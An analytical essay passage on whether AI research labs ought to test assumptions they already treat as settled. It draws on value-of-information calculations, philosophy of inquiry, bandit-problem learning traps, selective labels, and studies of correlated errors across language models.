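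The number format example shows why. A noisy test that raises an alarm 10% of the time whether or not the format does harm is useless. If the belief has a 5% chance of being false, raising the test's detection rate adds no value until it detects about 21% of harmful cases, because until then even an alarm leaves that chance below 10%. After that, each extra percentage point of detection adds 0.9 GPU-hours to the test's value. A lab that improved its test by a point or two and saw no benefit might give up long before the test became useful.

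*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) lists some practical effects of the nonconcavity. People won't buy small amounts of information, their demand can jump suddenly as the price changes, and they tend to specialize in producing particular kinds of information. *The Demand for Information* (Keppo, Moscarini and Smith, 2005) measures information by the number of independent observations and finds that the value of each extra observation starts at zero, rises to a peak and then declines. It also finds that the smallest amount worth spending on information averages more than 2.5% of what is at stake. These results suggest that a lab should usually test an assumption properly or leave it alone.

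But this result does not hold if the lab has no preference between carrying on and switching, which happens here when the chance is exactly 10%. Even the weakest evidence could then decide the choice, so any test that is better than useless has some value. Few labs will be so evenly balanced about a settled assumption.

Chade and Schlee describe a more useful exception, in which a particular result can occur only if the assumption is false. Such a result may be extremely rare, but it would prove the assumption false, so even a tiny chance of seeing it is worth something.

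Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, turns this into a general reply to Radner and Stiglitz. The same quantity of information can come in many forms. If someone chooses the best form for the decision at hand, the first small amount always has positive value, as long as the decision isn't trivial, and each further equal amount adds no more value than the one before. If someone chooses the worst form, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

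Suppose the lab drops the noisy comparison and instead checks its training logs for numbers too large for the compact format to store. This check catches only 28% of the cases where the format does harm, but it never gives a false alarm. If the belief has a 1% chance of being false, the check reduces the lab's uncertainty about as much as one run of the noisy test, but it is worth 5 GPU-hours while the noisy test is worth nothing. Even if it caught only 1% of harmful cases, it would be worth 0.18 GPU-hours.

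Labs can therefore use Whitmeyer's argument to make tests of confident beliefs more worthwhile, by looking for evidence that would be decisive if it turned up. But the argument doesn't make weak tests useful. Equipment and data usually determine what form a test takes, and a small test may well have no value. The check would also have to use very little compute, because 5 GPU-hours is still not much.

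### What expected information gain leaves out

Many automated systems rank experiments by expected information gain, because they can calculate it without knowing what anyone will do with the result. Dennis Lindley introduced the idea in 1956, according to *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), by applying Claude Shannon's measure of information to experiments. For a yes-or-no question, the uncertainty at probability p is

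H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Expected information gain is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A perfect test removes all uncertainty about a belief, so its expected gain is the entropy H(p), where p is the probability that the belief is false. That is 0.08 bits when p is 1%, 0.29 at 5% and 1 at 50%.

A convenient, equivalent way to score a noisy test is to take the uncertainty about its result and subtract the uncertainty that would remain if we already knew the truth. The subtracted part is noise, so a coin toss scores zero because all the uncertainty about its result is noise. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) credits this form to Houlsby and colleagues.

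The next table compares the two measures in the number-format example.

| Chance the assumption is false | Best choice without a test | Information gain, perfect test (bits) | Value, perfect test (GPU-hours) | Value, one noisy run (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Carry on | 0.08 | 18 | 0 |
| 5% | Carry on | 0.29 | 90 | 53 |
| 10% | Either | 0.47 | 180 | 126 |
| 50% | Switch | 1.00 | 100 | 0 |
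| 90% | Switch | 0.47 | 20 | 0 |

A test provides the most information when the assumption has a 50% chance of being false, but it is most valuable at 10%, where the lab is least sure whether to switch. At 50%, the lab should switch without testing. A noisy run wouldn't change that decision, because even if it raised no alarm, the assumption would still have an 18% chance of being false, which is high enough to justify switching. That run would provide 0.4 bits of information and be worth nothing. At 5%, the same run provides only 0.09 bits but is worth 53 GPU-hours.

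Ranking by information gain can undervalue tests of settled assumptions. A perfect test of an assumption with a 50% chance of being wrong scores more than three times as high as a perfect test of one with a 5% chance, although the two tests are worth nearly the same to the lab. The score also stays at 0.08 bits for an assumption with a 1% chance of being wrong, whether a mistake would waste 2,000 GPU-hours or two million.

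*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) shows that expected information gain equals the value of information in one special case, for someone whose job is to state probabilities and who is scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. Any change in that person's beliefs has some value because it changes their best answer. This is why a noisy run at 1% has an information gain of about 0.02 bits even though it is worth nothing to the lab.

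Information gain is a reasonable choice when a lab wants knowledge for decisions it can't yet foresee. When the lab knows the decision, as with the number format, it should use the value of information.

### How wrong does the probability have to be?

If the chance that the number format does harm really is 1%, the lab is right to refuse any test of it that takes more than 18 GPU-hours. The same limit applies to any combination of noisy runs, since none can be worth more than a perfect test. However, the loss of 2,000 GPU-hours covers only one training run, and a lab that counted every project using the format would put the loss higher.

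Scoring runs one at a time is a calculation error that the lab can correct without a better forecaster. The error matters most for noisy tests that need little compute. At 1%, scoring the runs together raises the test's value from zero to between 9.5 and 18 GPU-hours, which is enough to justify a run that takes 5 GPU-hours but not one that takes 50.

An error in the probability can do more damage. The perfect test, which takes 50 GPU-hours, is worth running once the chance that the belief is false passes 2.8%, so the lab would wrongly skip it if the forecaster's 1% were too low by a factor of three. Errors of that size are plausible, given how overconfident GPT-5.6 Sol was when it answered questions from evidence. If the belief about the number format really had an 18% chance of being false, roughly the error rate in those answers, a perfect test would be worth 164 GPU-hours, and a lab that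 couldn't run one should switch formats without testing.

The lab needs a fair estimate of how often assumptions like this one turn out to be false, but it doesn't need to know exactly how wrong the forecaster is about this one. Below the 10% threshold, the value of a perfect test is 1,800 GPU-hours times the chance that the assumption is false, so an average is enough. If the lab thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, it can use 3%, which makes the test worth 54 GPU-hours, slightly more than the test uses.

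Hammitt and Shlyakhter studied how much an overconfident starting probability can distort the value of information. They compared actual US energy demand in 1990 with 382 forecasts made between 1983 and 1987. The forecasts came with high and low estimates, which indicated how uncertain the forecasters thought they were. For simplicity, Hammitt and Shlyakhter assumed that the loss from an error grows with the square of its size. Under that assumption, the value of perfect information was 668 times what the forecasters' own uncertainty implied.

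Most of that gap came from a minority of very bad forecasts. Without the 67 whose errors were more than ten times the stated uncertainty, the factor fell from 668 to about 15. Squaring the errors exaggerates the effect of large misses, so we shouldn't expect a factor of 668 for experiments. But most of the value of checking a large group of settled assumptions would probably also come from the few that were badly wrong.

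Overconfidence can make information look more valuable than it is. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give one example, and the number format provides another. If the forecaster said 10% when the right figure was 50%, the lab would value a perfect test at 180 GPU-hours instead of 100. At 50%, it should already be planning to switch. For beliefs that a lab is nearly sure of, however, overconfidence usually makes a test look less valuable than it is, because the correct chance of falsehood is likely to be closer to the point where the lab would change its plans.

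In the extreme case, a forecaster returns a single prediction with no uncertainty, as in ranking by predicted gain. Hammitt and Shlyakhter note that the calculated value of information is then zero. A lab that treats such a prediction as certain would never see a reason to test anything, however large the stakes.

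## Is it reasonable to test what you already believe?

A value-of-information calculation represents confidence in a claim as a number, and any number below 100% leaves some chance that a test will be useful. People rarely think about settled assumptions this way. An engineer who believes that the lab's benchmark tracks real work uses the benchmark and thinks about something else. Some philosophers argue that belief should work like this, and that it is irrational to investigate a question while believing an answer to it. If they are right, the test of the benchmark may deserve its low rank for a reason unrelated to cost.

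### Belief as a closed question

In *Inquiry and Belief*, the philosopher Jane Friedman (2017) asks what makes an activity an inquiry. A detective who drives to a suspect's home and knocks on the door is inquiring because he is trying to find out who robbed a bank. An actor preparing for a role could do the same things without inquiring into anything. Friedman concludes that every inquirer has a questioning attitude, such as curiosity, towards a question that is still open for them.

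Friedman then describes three versions of a murder case for the fictional detective Inspector Morse. In the first, Morse investigates as usual. In the second, he is the murderer and pretends to investigate to avoid suspicion. In the third, he pretends to investigate because an enemy has planted false memories that make him believe he is the murderer. In the last two versions, Morse questions witnesses but isn't curious about who did it, because believing he knows the answer is enough to close the question, even when the belief is false.

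Friedman draws from these cases the norm that one ought not to inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it. People can break this norm, for instance by wondering where their keys are when they have momentarily forgotten that they know. But Friedman considers it incoherent to inquire while believing an answer, much like believing a claim and its opposite. This would explain why it sounds odd to say "Morse killed the doctor, but I wonder who killed the doctor."

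The norm applies only to what someone believes and asks at the same moment. A person who believed an answer yesterday may have excellent reason to reopen the question today, as long as they suspend the belief first. They may also keep the belief and collect evidence to persuade a stubborn friend. Friedman's claim that belief settles a question implies nothing about whether the believer should inquire later, so it doesn't justify giving up all plans to test a settled assumption.

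### Checking the stove

Suppose you believe that you turned the stove off, but you go back to the kitchen to check. Friedman and her critics agree that this can be reasonable, but they disagree about whether you should keep the belief while you check. On Friedman's view, a fully rational person suspends it until they have looked. Woodard, in *Why Double-Check?*, argues that you can keep believing, and even knowing, that the stove is off.

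Woodard's argument rests on reasons for checking that apply even when you know the answer. A student who has solved an equation and found x = 15 puts 15 back into the equation to become more confident in the answer. Biologists who have seen certain dense bodies in blood platelets with a light microscope look again with an electron microscope. Because the two instruments rely on different physical processes, a fault in one is unlikely to affect the other. People may also check to become certain, or to make a belief more likely to survive later evidence.

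Friedman's view has an awkward consequence. Two students in an exam might both know the answer, while only the better-prepared one has time to check it. If checking means giving up the belief, the better-prepared student temporarily knows less than the other. *Inquiring and Making Sure* (Haziza, 2023) proposes, as a compromise, that double-checking is a way of making sure that one has knowledge and so still aims at knowledge.

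Millson (2020), in *Seeking Confirmation*, finds similar evidence in ordinary speech. A listener can answer the question "Jim smokes, doesn't he?" with "That's not true", as if the speaker had made a statement. Millson takes this as a sign that the speaker already believes that Jim smokes. Friedman could reply, he suggests, that the speaker is expressing only high confidence, not belief. But that reply requires giving up the Lockean thesis, the view that to believe something is to have enough confidence in it. It also doesn't explain why people can ask such questions when they could just as well assert the answer.

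Falbo proposes a looser norm in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*. Under this norm, inquiry is impermissible if it is rational to be sure that it won't improve what one knows or understands, and finding a mistake counts as an improvement. Falbo's example is Gertrude, who wonders why Bertrand Russell quit smoking. Russell never quit, so her question has no true answer, but she may discover her error by asking it. A lab may be in the same position if it asks why a new training mixture made its model more useful when it has only seen a higher benchmark score.

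The critics seem right that careful people check things without first giving up their beliefs. However, Falbo's norm permits the benchmark test along with thousands of others, and it doesn't help in choosing among them. Friedman also points out, and the objections don't refute, that people who already believe an answer tend to accept evidence that agrees with it and explain away the rest. A lab could reduce that bias by writing down, before the test, which results would count against the benchmark.

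### Is evidence against what you know always misleading?

Saul Kripke devised a paradox that seems to justify refusing to look at new evidence. If I know that a claim is true, any evidence against it must be misleading. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. So once I know something, I may disregard any future evidence against it.

Harman (1973), in *Thought, Selections*, introduced the paradox to the literature and gave what became the standard answer. Suppose a library detective sees Tom steal a book and knows that Tom did it. Tom's mother then testifies that Tom was thousands of miles away and has an identical twin. She is lying, but if the detective hears this and has no reason to doubt her, the detective is no longer justified in believing that Tom is the thief. The detective therefore no longer knows that Tom did it, and so no longer knows that the testimony is misleading.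 Knowing something now doesn't entitle people to ignore later evidence, because they may no longer know it once they have that evidence.

Harman explains why a lab shouldn't ignore contrary evidence once it has it, but not why it shouldn't avoid that evidence beforehand. This gap matters because a forecaster ranks a test before anyone runs it, while the lab still takes itself to know that the benchmark is sound. *Fallibility and Dogmatism* (Salow, 2024) examines this remaining puzzle.

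One reply, based on the value of information, is that nearly everything we know has some chance of being false, and the benefit of finding an error can outweigh the greater chance of being misled. Salow thinks the puzzle can be solved with fewer assumptions. He argues that in many supposed examples, the believer doesn't expect contrary evidence. Someone who reads in the *Times* that Arsenal won will normally believe that the *Guardian* reports a win too, and so has no reason to avoid the *Guardian*.

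The case is harder when the believer thinks strong contrary evidence might turn up. The dogmatist reasons that a supportive result would change nothing, while a contrary one would destroy a true belief, so avoiding the test is never worse and may be better. Salow replies that we should compare testing and not testing on the supposition that they lead to different outcomes. For the lab, that means supposing the test has produced strong evidence against the benchmark. On that supposition, the lab can no longer take for granted that the benchmark is sound, or that it would have been better off not knowing.

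The dogmatist is often right to dismiss a single noisy result. In the number-format example, where the initial chance of harm is 1%, more than 90% of first alarms are false. But three independent alarms in a row would raise the chance of harm to 84%, and a lab that dismissed each alarm as it came would never consider them together.

### What does a probability of 99% settle?

Most people would act without hesitation on a claim that is 99% likely to be true. Whether that probability settles the question depends on what belief is.

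Friedman holds that a question can remain open even when you are very confident of the answer. If someone tosses four fair coins out of your sight, there is a 93.75% chance that they didn't all land heads, but you can reasonably wonder whether they did. The same is true with seven coins, where the chance is 99.2%. In these examples, though, you have no evidence about how the coins landed. Friedman claims only that 99% confidence isn't enough by itself to close a question. A lab that is 99% confident in its benchmark, but hasn't formed an outright belief, can therefore investigate it without incoherence.

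Harman also rejects the idea that we believe whatever has a probability above 99%. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, but it would be paradoxical to believe this of every ticket that it will lose. Similarly, a lab with 1,000 assumptions, each 99% likely to be true, has good reason to rely on each one but not to believe that all of them are true.

Under the Lockean thesis, 99% confidence counts as belief if the threshold is 95%, and Friedman's norm would then require the lab to suspend that belief before investigating. If belief requires 100% confidence, as some philosophers hold, the question is still open at 99%. The threshold hardly matters for Woodard and Falbo, who hold that the lab may believe the claim and still test it. Beddor (2024), in *Inquiry beyond knowledge*, argues that inquiry aims to improve our degrees of confidence, so a test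 can be worthwhile even if the lab already knows the answer. A lab that is merely confident can't conclude that all contrary evidence must be misleading, so 99% confidence alone doesn't lead to Kripke's paradox.

All of these views allow the lab to test a claim rated 99% likely to be true, whether or not it has to suspend a belief first, but none of them gives it a reason to pay for the test.

### The case for leaving settled claims alone

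*Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) describes an 1879 note by Peirce, an American philosopher, as an economic model for selecting research projects. In *Economy of Research*, Peirce argues that as knowledge becomes fuller and more precise, each further improvement adds less value and costs more. Beyond some point, another check on a well-supported claim costs more than it is worth, and the money should go to a question about which less is known.

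This is a strong argument against testing everything, but two of Peirce's other points favour testing the benchmark. He writes that knowledge that leads to other knowledge is worth more in proportion to the trouble it saves, which favours checking claims that many others depend on. In *The Evaluation of Exactitude*, he also recalls a comic survey of the road from San Francisco to the Mission of Dolores. The surveyor, Phoenix, measured one part of the distance at great expense and took the other from a driver's guess. Because the guess was so uncertain, measuring the first part more precisely was useless. A lab does much the same if it measures every improvement to a tenth of a point on a benchmark whose connection to real work it has never checked.

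Thomas Kuhn gave a different defence of leaving settled claims alone in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Most research, which Kuhn called normal science, takes a shared framework for granted and uses it to solve detailed puzzles. When a puzzle goes unsolved, colleagues usually blame the researcher rather than the framework. Kuhn thought this confidence in the framework lets scientists study narrow problems in a depth they could not reach if they kept arguing about fundamentals. It also helps them find errors, since only someone with precise expectations can notice that a result is slightly wrong.

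Kuhn's defence works best when ordinary research can produce results that clash with the framework. Astronomers who take a theory of planetary motion for granted will still notice when a planet isn't where the theory predicts. But researchers who assume that a benchmark tracks real work can't tell from its scores that it has stopped doing so. Someone has to plan a test of an assumption like this.

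### Severe tests and fixed assumptions

In the 1970 essay "Normal Science and Its Dangers", Karl Popper accepted that Kuhn's normal science exists but thought scientists should be trained to criticize their framework. He also held that a claim earns support only by surviving severe tests, ones it would probably fail if it were false. The benchmark test could easily be too mild by this standard. If the lab compared its best model with one from five years earlier, the newer model would probably be more useful even if the benchmark had become a poor guide to small improvements. A severe test would compare models whose scores differ by only as much as the gains the lab uses to make decisions.

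Popper's demand needs limits too. A lab with room for ten experiments can't use it to decide which claims to test first. Popper also conceded that some dogmatism is useful, because scientists who abandon a theory at the first difficulty never learn how much it can explain.

No experiment can test everything at once. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a failed prediction counts against a group of assumptions without showing which one is wrong. When the lab gives twenty past models to engineers, it assumes that the engineers can recognize useful work, that the jobs are typical, and that each model's version is labeled correctly. If the higher-scoring models turn out to be no more useful, any of these assumptions could be wrong, or the benchmark could be. To interpret the result, the lab must take most of these assumptions for granted.

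But the lab needn't hold the same assumptions fixed in every test. It can check the engineers' judgement in another experiment, by having two groups rate the same work, and check the labels against its stored files. According to Popper, researchers leave most background knowledge unquestioned while they work on a problem, but any part of it may become the problem later. A few claims, such as the basic rules of arithmetic, may be involved in every test the lab could run, but the benchmark claim isn't one of them. A test of that claim only has to avoid relying on the benchmark, just as Woodard's biologists used a second microscope that worked differently from the first.

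A team adjusting the learning-rate schedule can therefore take the benchmark for granted throughout its project. Otherwise, the team would argue about the benchmark after every disappointing score. Another team can test the benchmark in the meantime, or the same team can test it after the project ends. Even Friedman's norm allows this, since it lets one person investigate what another believes and lets anyone reopen a question later. A lab can rely on an assumption in one project and schedule a test of it elsewhere, provided the lab is prepared to revisit the project if the assumption fails.

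## Do later results correct a mistaken ranking?

The forecaster gets no results from experiments it ranked too low to run, so it can improve for years and still give the benchmark claim the same mistaken 98% probability. A lab therefore can't count on later results to correct such mistakes, and it still has reason to schedule tests of its settled assumptions.

### Getting stuck on the worse option

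Statisticians use bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), to study this difficulty. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the chosen option.

Suppose a lab has two programs for filtering training text. Filter A improves the model in 60% of projects and filter B in 50%, but the lab doesn't know this. It tries each filter once, then always uses the one with the better record. If A fails and B succeeds, A's observed success rate stays at zero and B's stays above zero however often B later fails, so the lab never tries A again. This happens 20% of the time (a 40% chance that A fails times a 50% chance that B succeeds).

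Further results don't help, because they all come from B. After 1,000 projects, the lab knows quite precisely that B works about half the time, but still has only one result for A. Anyone there would say B is the better filter and could point to years of experience with it.

A more careful lab would treat one failure as weak evidence. If it started by considering every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, it would estimate A's rate at 33% after the failure and B's at 67% after the success. It would then return to A if B's estimate ever fell below 33%. But B works half the time, so the chance of this happening is only about 15%.

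*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that always choosing the best-looking option can fail in this way even when the chooser starts with many results for each option. It also describes earlier research showing that the method can work well when very many options are nearly as good as the best one, or when circumstances vary so much between choices that the chooser ends up trying everything anyway. Learning-rate schedules may fit the first exception, since missing the best of 500 matters little if fifty others are almost as good, but the benchmark test has no such substitutes.

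### Why planning ahead may not be enough

So far, the lab has ignored what it might learn from a trial. A lab that planned ahead would sometimes run trials to learn from them. But even a perfect planner can stop doing so too early if it values early successes more than late ones.

Suppose the lab already knows that filter B works in 50% of projects. A new filter, C, works in either 60% or 40% of projects, and the two rates are equally likely. The lab values a success one project later at 90% of a success now. Its best plan is to use C until C's failures outnumber its successes by two, and then go back to B permanently. Even if C is the better filter, the lab has a 44% chance of dropping it at some point.

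The table shows how this changes as the lab becomes more patient.

| Weight on a success one project later | Excess of failures at which the lab drops C | Lab's probability, by then, that C is better | Chance of dropping C if it is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no planning ahead) | 1 | 40% | 67% |
| 90% | 2 | 31% | 44% |
| 99% | 6 | 8% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 11 | 1% | 1% |

Discounting matters because it limits what the lab can gain by learning. If C is better, using it brings an extra 0.1 successes per project. At a weight of 90%, the extra successes from all future projects add up to

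0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1 success

Without discounting, the sum would be infinite, and even a tiny chance that C is better would justify another trial. With discounting, the lab multiplies a finite gain by the probability that C is better. Once that probability is low enough, the product is smaller than the expected loss from trying C again. There is always some chance that bad luck will bring the probability that low, because this takes only a limited number of projects. The lab then stops using C, and the probability never changes again because there are no new results.

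The lab can make this mistake without being overconfident. At a weight of 99.9%, it drops C when it is about 99% sure that C is worse, and it is perfectly calibrated, because about 1% of the filters it drops at that point really are better. It leaves those errors uncorrected because the expected loss from looking for them exceeds the expected gain. This justifies leaving some settled assumptions untested, provided the lab has counted everything that depends on them. If ten other teams would also switch to C, the gain from learning is much larger while the expected loss from a trial is the same, so the lab should keep testing C for longer.

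Economists call this incomplete learning. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a shop choosing among a few prices may settle permanently on the wrong one, even if it follows the best possible plan. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, found that in a much wider class of problems the planner's beliefs always converge, but not always to the truth. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, traced incomplete learning in bandit problems to discounting future rewards.

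Many labs plan one budget period at a time, which has a similar effect. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a series of people who each make a fixed number of choices, plan those choices perfectly, and pass on all the results to the next person. Each person may explore a little for their own benefit, but the series can still give up on the better option, however many choices each person has.

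Learning can also fade gradually. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, call an action uninformative if its results would look the same whatever the truth is. Most of the lab's experiments are uninformative about its benchmark because they only produce more scores. A belief is critical if the best immediate action under it is uninformative. When the lab's belief is close to a critical one, its best immediate action is almost uninformative, so it learns only a little from each result.

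Suppose each result either halves the distance between the lab's belief and the critical belief or increases it by half, with equal probability. The average distance stays the same. But one decrease and one increase together leave the distance at 75% of its original value (0.5 × 1.5), so over many rounds the belief usually approaches the critical belief and the lab learns less and less. Loertscher and McLennan call this a learning trap. They prove that it can happen to planners who give the future some weight, but not too much. A very patient planner would generally avoid actions that are almost uninformative.

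### When the forecaster leaves out the truth

In these examples, the chooser considers the truth possible. A misspecified model leaves the truth out, which is the same as giving it a probability of zero. Bayes' rule updates a claim by multiplying its prior probability, so a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the later results are.

*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) gives the example of a seller who can set a low, middle or high price. She is sure that customers are either insensitive to price, which would make the high price best, or sensitive to it, which would make the low price best. In fact, they are insensitive when the price is low and sensitive when it is high. The table gives the average profit at each price, scaled to keep the numbers simple.

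| Price | Predicted if customers are insensitive | Predicted if customers are sensitive | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| High | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

If the seller is fairly sure that customers are insensitive, she sets the high price and expects a profit of 1. She gets −1.3, which is 2.3 below that prediction but only 1.7 above the −3 predicted for sensitive customers. The results therefore shift her towards thinking that customers are sensitive. If she becomes sure of that, she sets the low price, and the results shift her back towards thinking that they are insensitive.

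An impatient seller who is unsure about her customers sets the middle price, where both theories predict a profit of 0. No result at that price can favour one theory over the other, so her belief stops changing and she keeps the price. A patient seller expects to gain a lot by finding out which theory is true, so she never sets the middle price and switches between the high and low prices forever. The noisier the profits, the more patient she must be to keep experimenting.

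Patience makes this seller worse off. She averages −1.3, when the middle price would give her −0.3. She won't discover this however much data she collects, because she uses the data only to compare two false theories. She could find the problem by checking whether an average of −1.3 fits either theory. A lab can check its forecaster the same way, by looking for results that fit none of the forecaster's explanations.

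Such a learner may settle at what economists call a Berk–Nash equilibrium. At this equilibrium, the learner takes the best action given its belief, and that belief fits the results of the action better than any other the learner considers, though it may be false. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) shows that if a misspecified learner's behaviour settles, it must settle at a particular kind of Berk–Nash equilibrium. If there are several, the learner's initial beliefs can determine which one it reaches.

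The lab may be in an equilibrium like this with its benchmark. If the forecaster takes for granted that higher scores mean more useful models, the lab's best action is to run the changes with the highest predicted scores. Those runs produce more scores, which the forecaster may predict very well. The lab would then have more trouble discovering its mistake than the seller, because its results fit its theory and checking the fit would reveal no problem. A forecaster that gives the benchmark claim 98% hasn't ruled out that the claim is false, and a good test could still change that probability, but the forecaster ranks that test 83rd.

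### Learning only from the chosen experiments

A bank finds out whether applicants repay their loans only if it lends to them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studies this problem, known as selective labels, in which past decisions hide the true outcome for some cases. In an extreme example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one type of case and every case of that type turns out well, so all the data it ever receives match its predictions.

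Retraining a forecaster only on experiments it selected corrects undue optimism much better than undue pessimism. If the forecaster overrates an experiment, the lab runs it, gets a poor result and adds that result to the training data. But the lab archives proposals the forecaster underrates, so it never finds out that they deserved a higher ranking.

The forecaster's measured accuracy can even rise without any forecast getting better. Suppose it is right about 80% of experiments on learning rates and 50% of experiments on training text. If the lab runs five of each, measured accuracy should be about 65%. If poor results with training text then lead the forecaster to recommend ten learning-rate experiments, measured accuracy should rise to about 80%, even though its accuracy on each subject hasn't changed. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021)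 similarly warns that in lending and criminal justice, judging a model only on cases with known outcomes can be highly misleading.

Statisticians often correct for a biased sample by giving more weight to under-represented kinds of cases, but a lab that has never tested a settled assumption has no such cases to reweight. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that standard corrections often fail when outcomes are recorded only for selected cases ("selective labels"). They propose filling in some of the missing outcomes with expert judgement where experts consistently agree. This may be sensible for medical diagnosis, but it would be circular for settled assumptions, since experts' agreement is the reason nobody tests them.

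The lab does get some results it didn't select. If customers found its higher-scoring models less useful, they would complain or leave, and the lab might eventually suspect the benchmark. But this evidence arrives late and could have many other causes, such as a higher price or a better competitor. The lab could also choose a few tests at random, which would give the forecaster some results that don't depend on its own ranking.

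### Would another lab find the mistake?

Even if one lab never tests its benchmark, another might run a similar test and publish the result. This is less likely if the labs' forecasters make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five labs has a 20% chance of wrongly giving the test a low rank. All five will do so only about three times in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they always make the same error.

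Language models make many of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four possible answers, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

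Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews, but around 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, but the result suggests that if 20 labs ranked the same experiments this way and each ran its top quarter, a large share might never be run.

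The pattern has continued in newer models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems. That is 5.2% of the total, more than twice the 2.3% expected from how often pairs of models failed together, so comparing models two at a time can underestimate how often a whole group fails together. But 17 is a small number, and any mistake in the answer key would make every model look wrong on the same problem.

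Forecasts of real events show similar overlap. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. At 0.77, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. These models are old. The comparison with people is also rough, because any two forecasters will tend to miss the same unexpected events. Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced expert human forecasters, but the study was too small to rule out an influence.

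A lab therefore gains less than it might hope from polling several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4%, so a dissenting model was sometimes right when the majority was wrong. A lab could treat a dissenting forecast as a reason to look more closely at an assumption, even when the majority is confident.

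The choice of dissenter matters too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often models made the same errors when judging which of two answers was better. On one standard set of answers, the correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 for a leading model and a typical open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download. The open-weight models were less accurate, so more of their disagreements would be false alarms.

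### Is AI making research more uniform?

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that training pushes language models towards consensus. Like Lee, they note that models learn from papers that seldom report failures. Developers then train the models further on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer familiar ones. People who rate answers to scientific questions have often learned from the same literature as the models. Bisht and colleagues conclude that larger models trained in the same way would probably converge on the same ideas.

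To test for this, they gave 12 models from four providers about 100 papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For the materials papers, hypotheses from different providers' models scored 0.64 on average, not far below the 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. Ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6. The models produced similar hypotheses, but the experiment doesn't show that training on ratings is the cause. Some similarity is also to be expected when every model has just read the same paper.

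Published science shows some evidence of narrowing. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, a 2026 study in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. They used a language model to map the papers so that those on similar topics were close together, then measured how widely samples of papers spread out. Papers that used AI spread 4.63% less widely than papers that didn't, and the scientists who followed up on them engaged with one another 22% less. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, so each had good reason to adopt it whatever the effect on the field.

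In most of those papers, scientists used conventional machine learning to analyse data, not to choose experiments. Machine learning works best where data are plentiful, which may explain much of the narrowing. A forecaster trained on past results could have a similar effect, since its training data would also cover well-studied topics best, but Hao and colleagues didn't test this.

Other studies suggest the opposite. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI use with more novel research, although the effect depends on how scientists use it. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on other proteins. Scientists kept determining structures by experiment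 at almost the same rate, using the predictions to help.

AlphaFold's predictions made it easier to start work on neglected proteins, and nobody had to use them to decide which proteins to leave out. A lab that sets a cutoff based on forecasts, however, is using them to exclude experiments. The encouraging result from AlphaFold therefore shows that AI need not narrow research, but it is weak evidence about forecasters that rank experiments.

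### How long should scientists disagree?

If every lab reads the same results and follows the same forecaster, one unlucky early result can turn all of them against a good idea. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who face a bandit problem together. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a version in which one method works half the time and the other slightly more often. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better, and sees their own results and those of connected colleagues. Zollman found that in some settings, when scientists saw fewer of each other's results, the community was more likely to find the better method but took longer.

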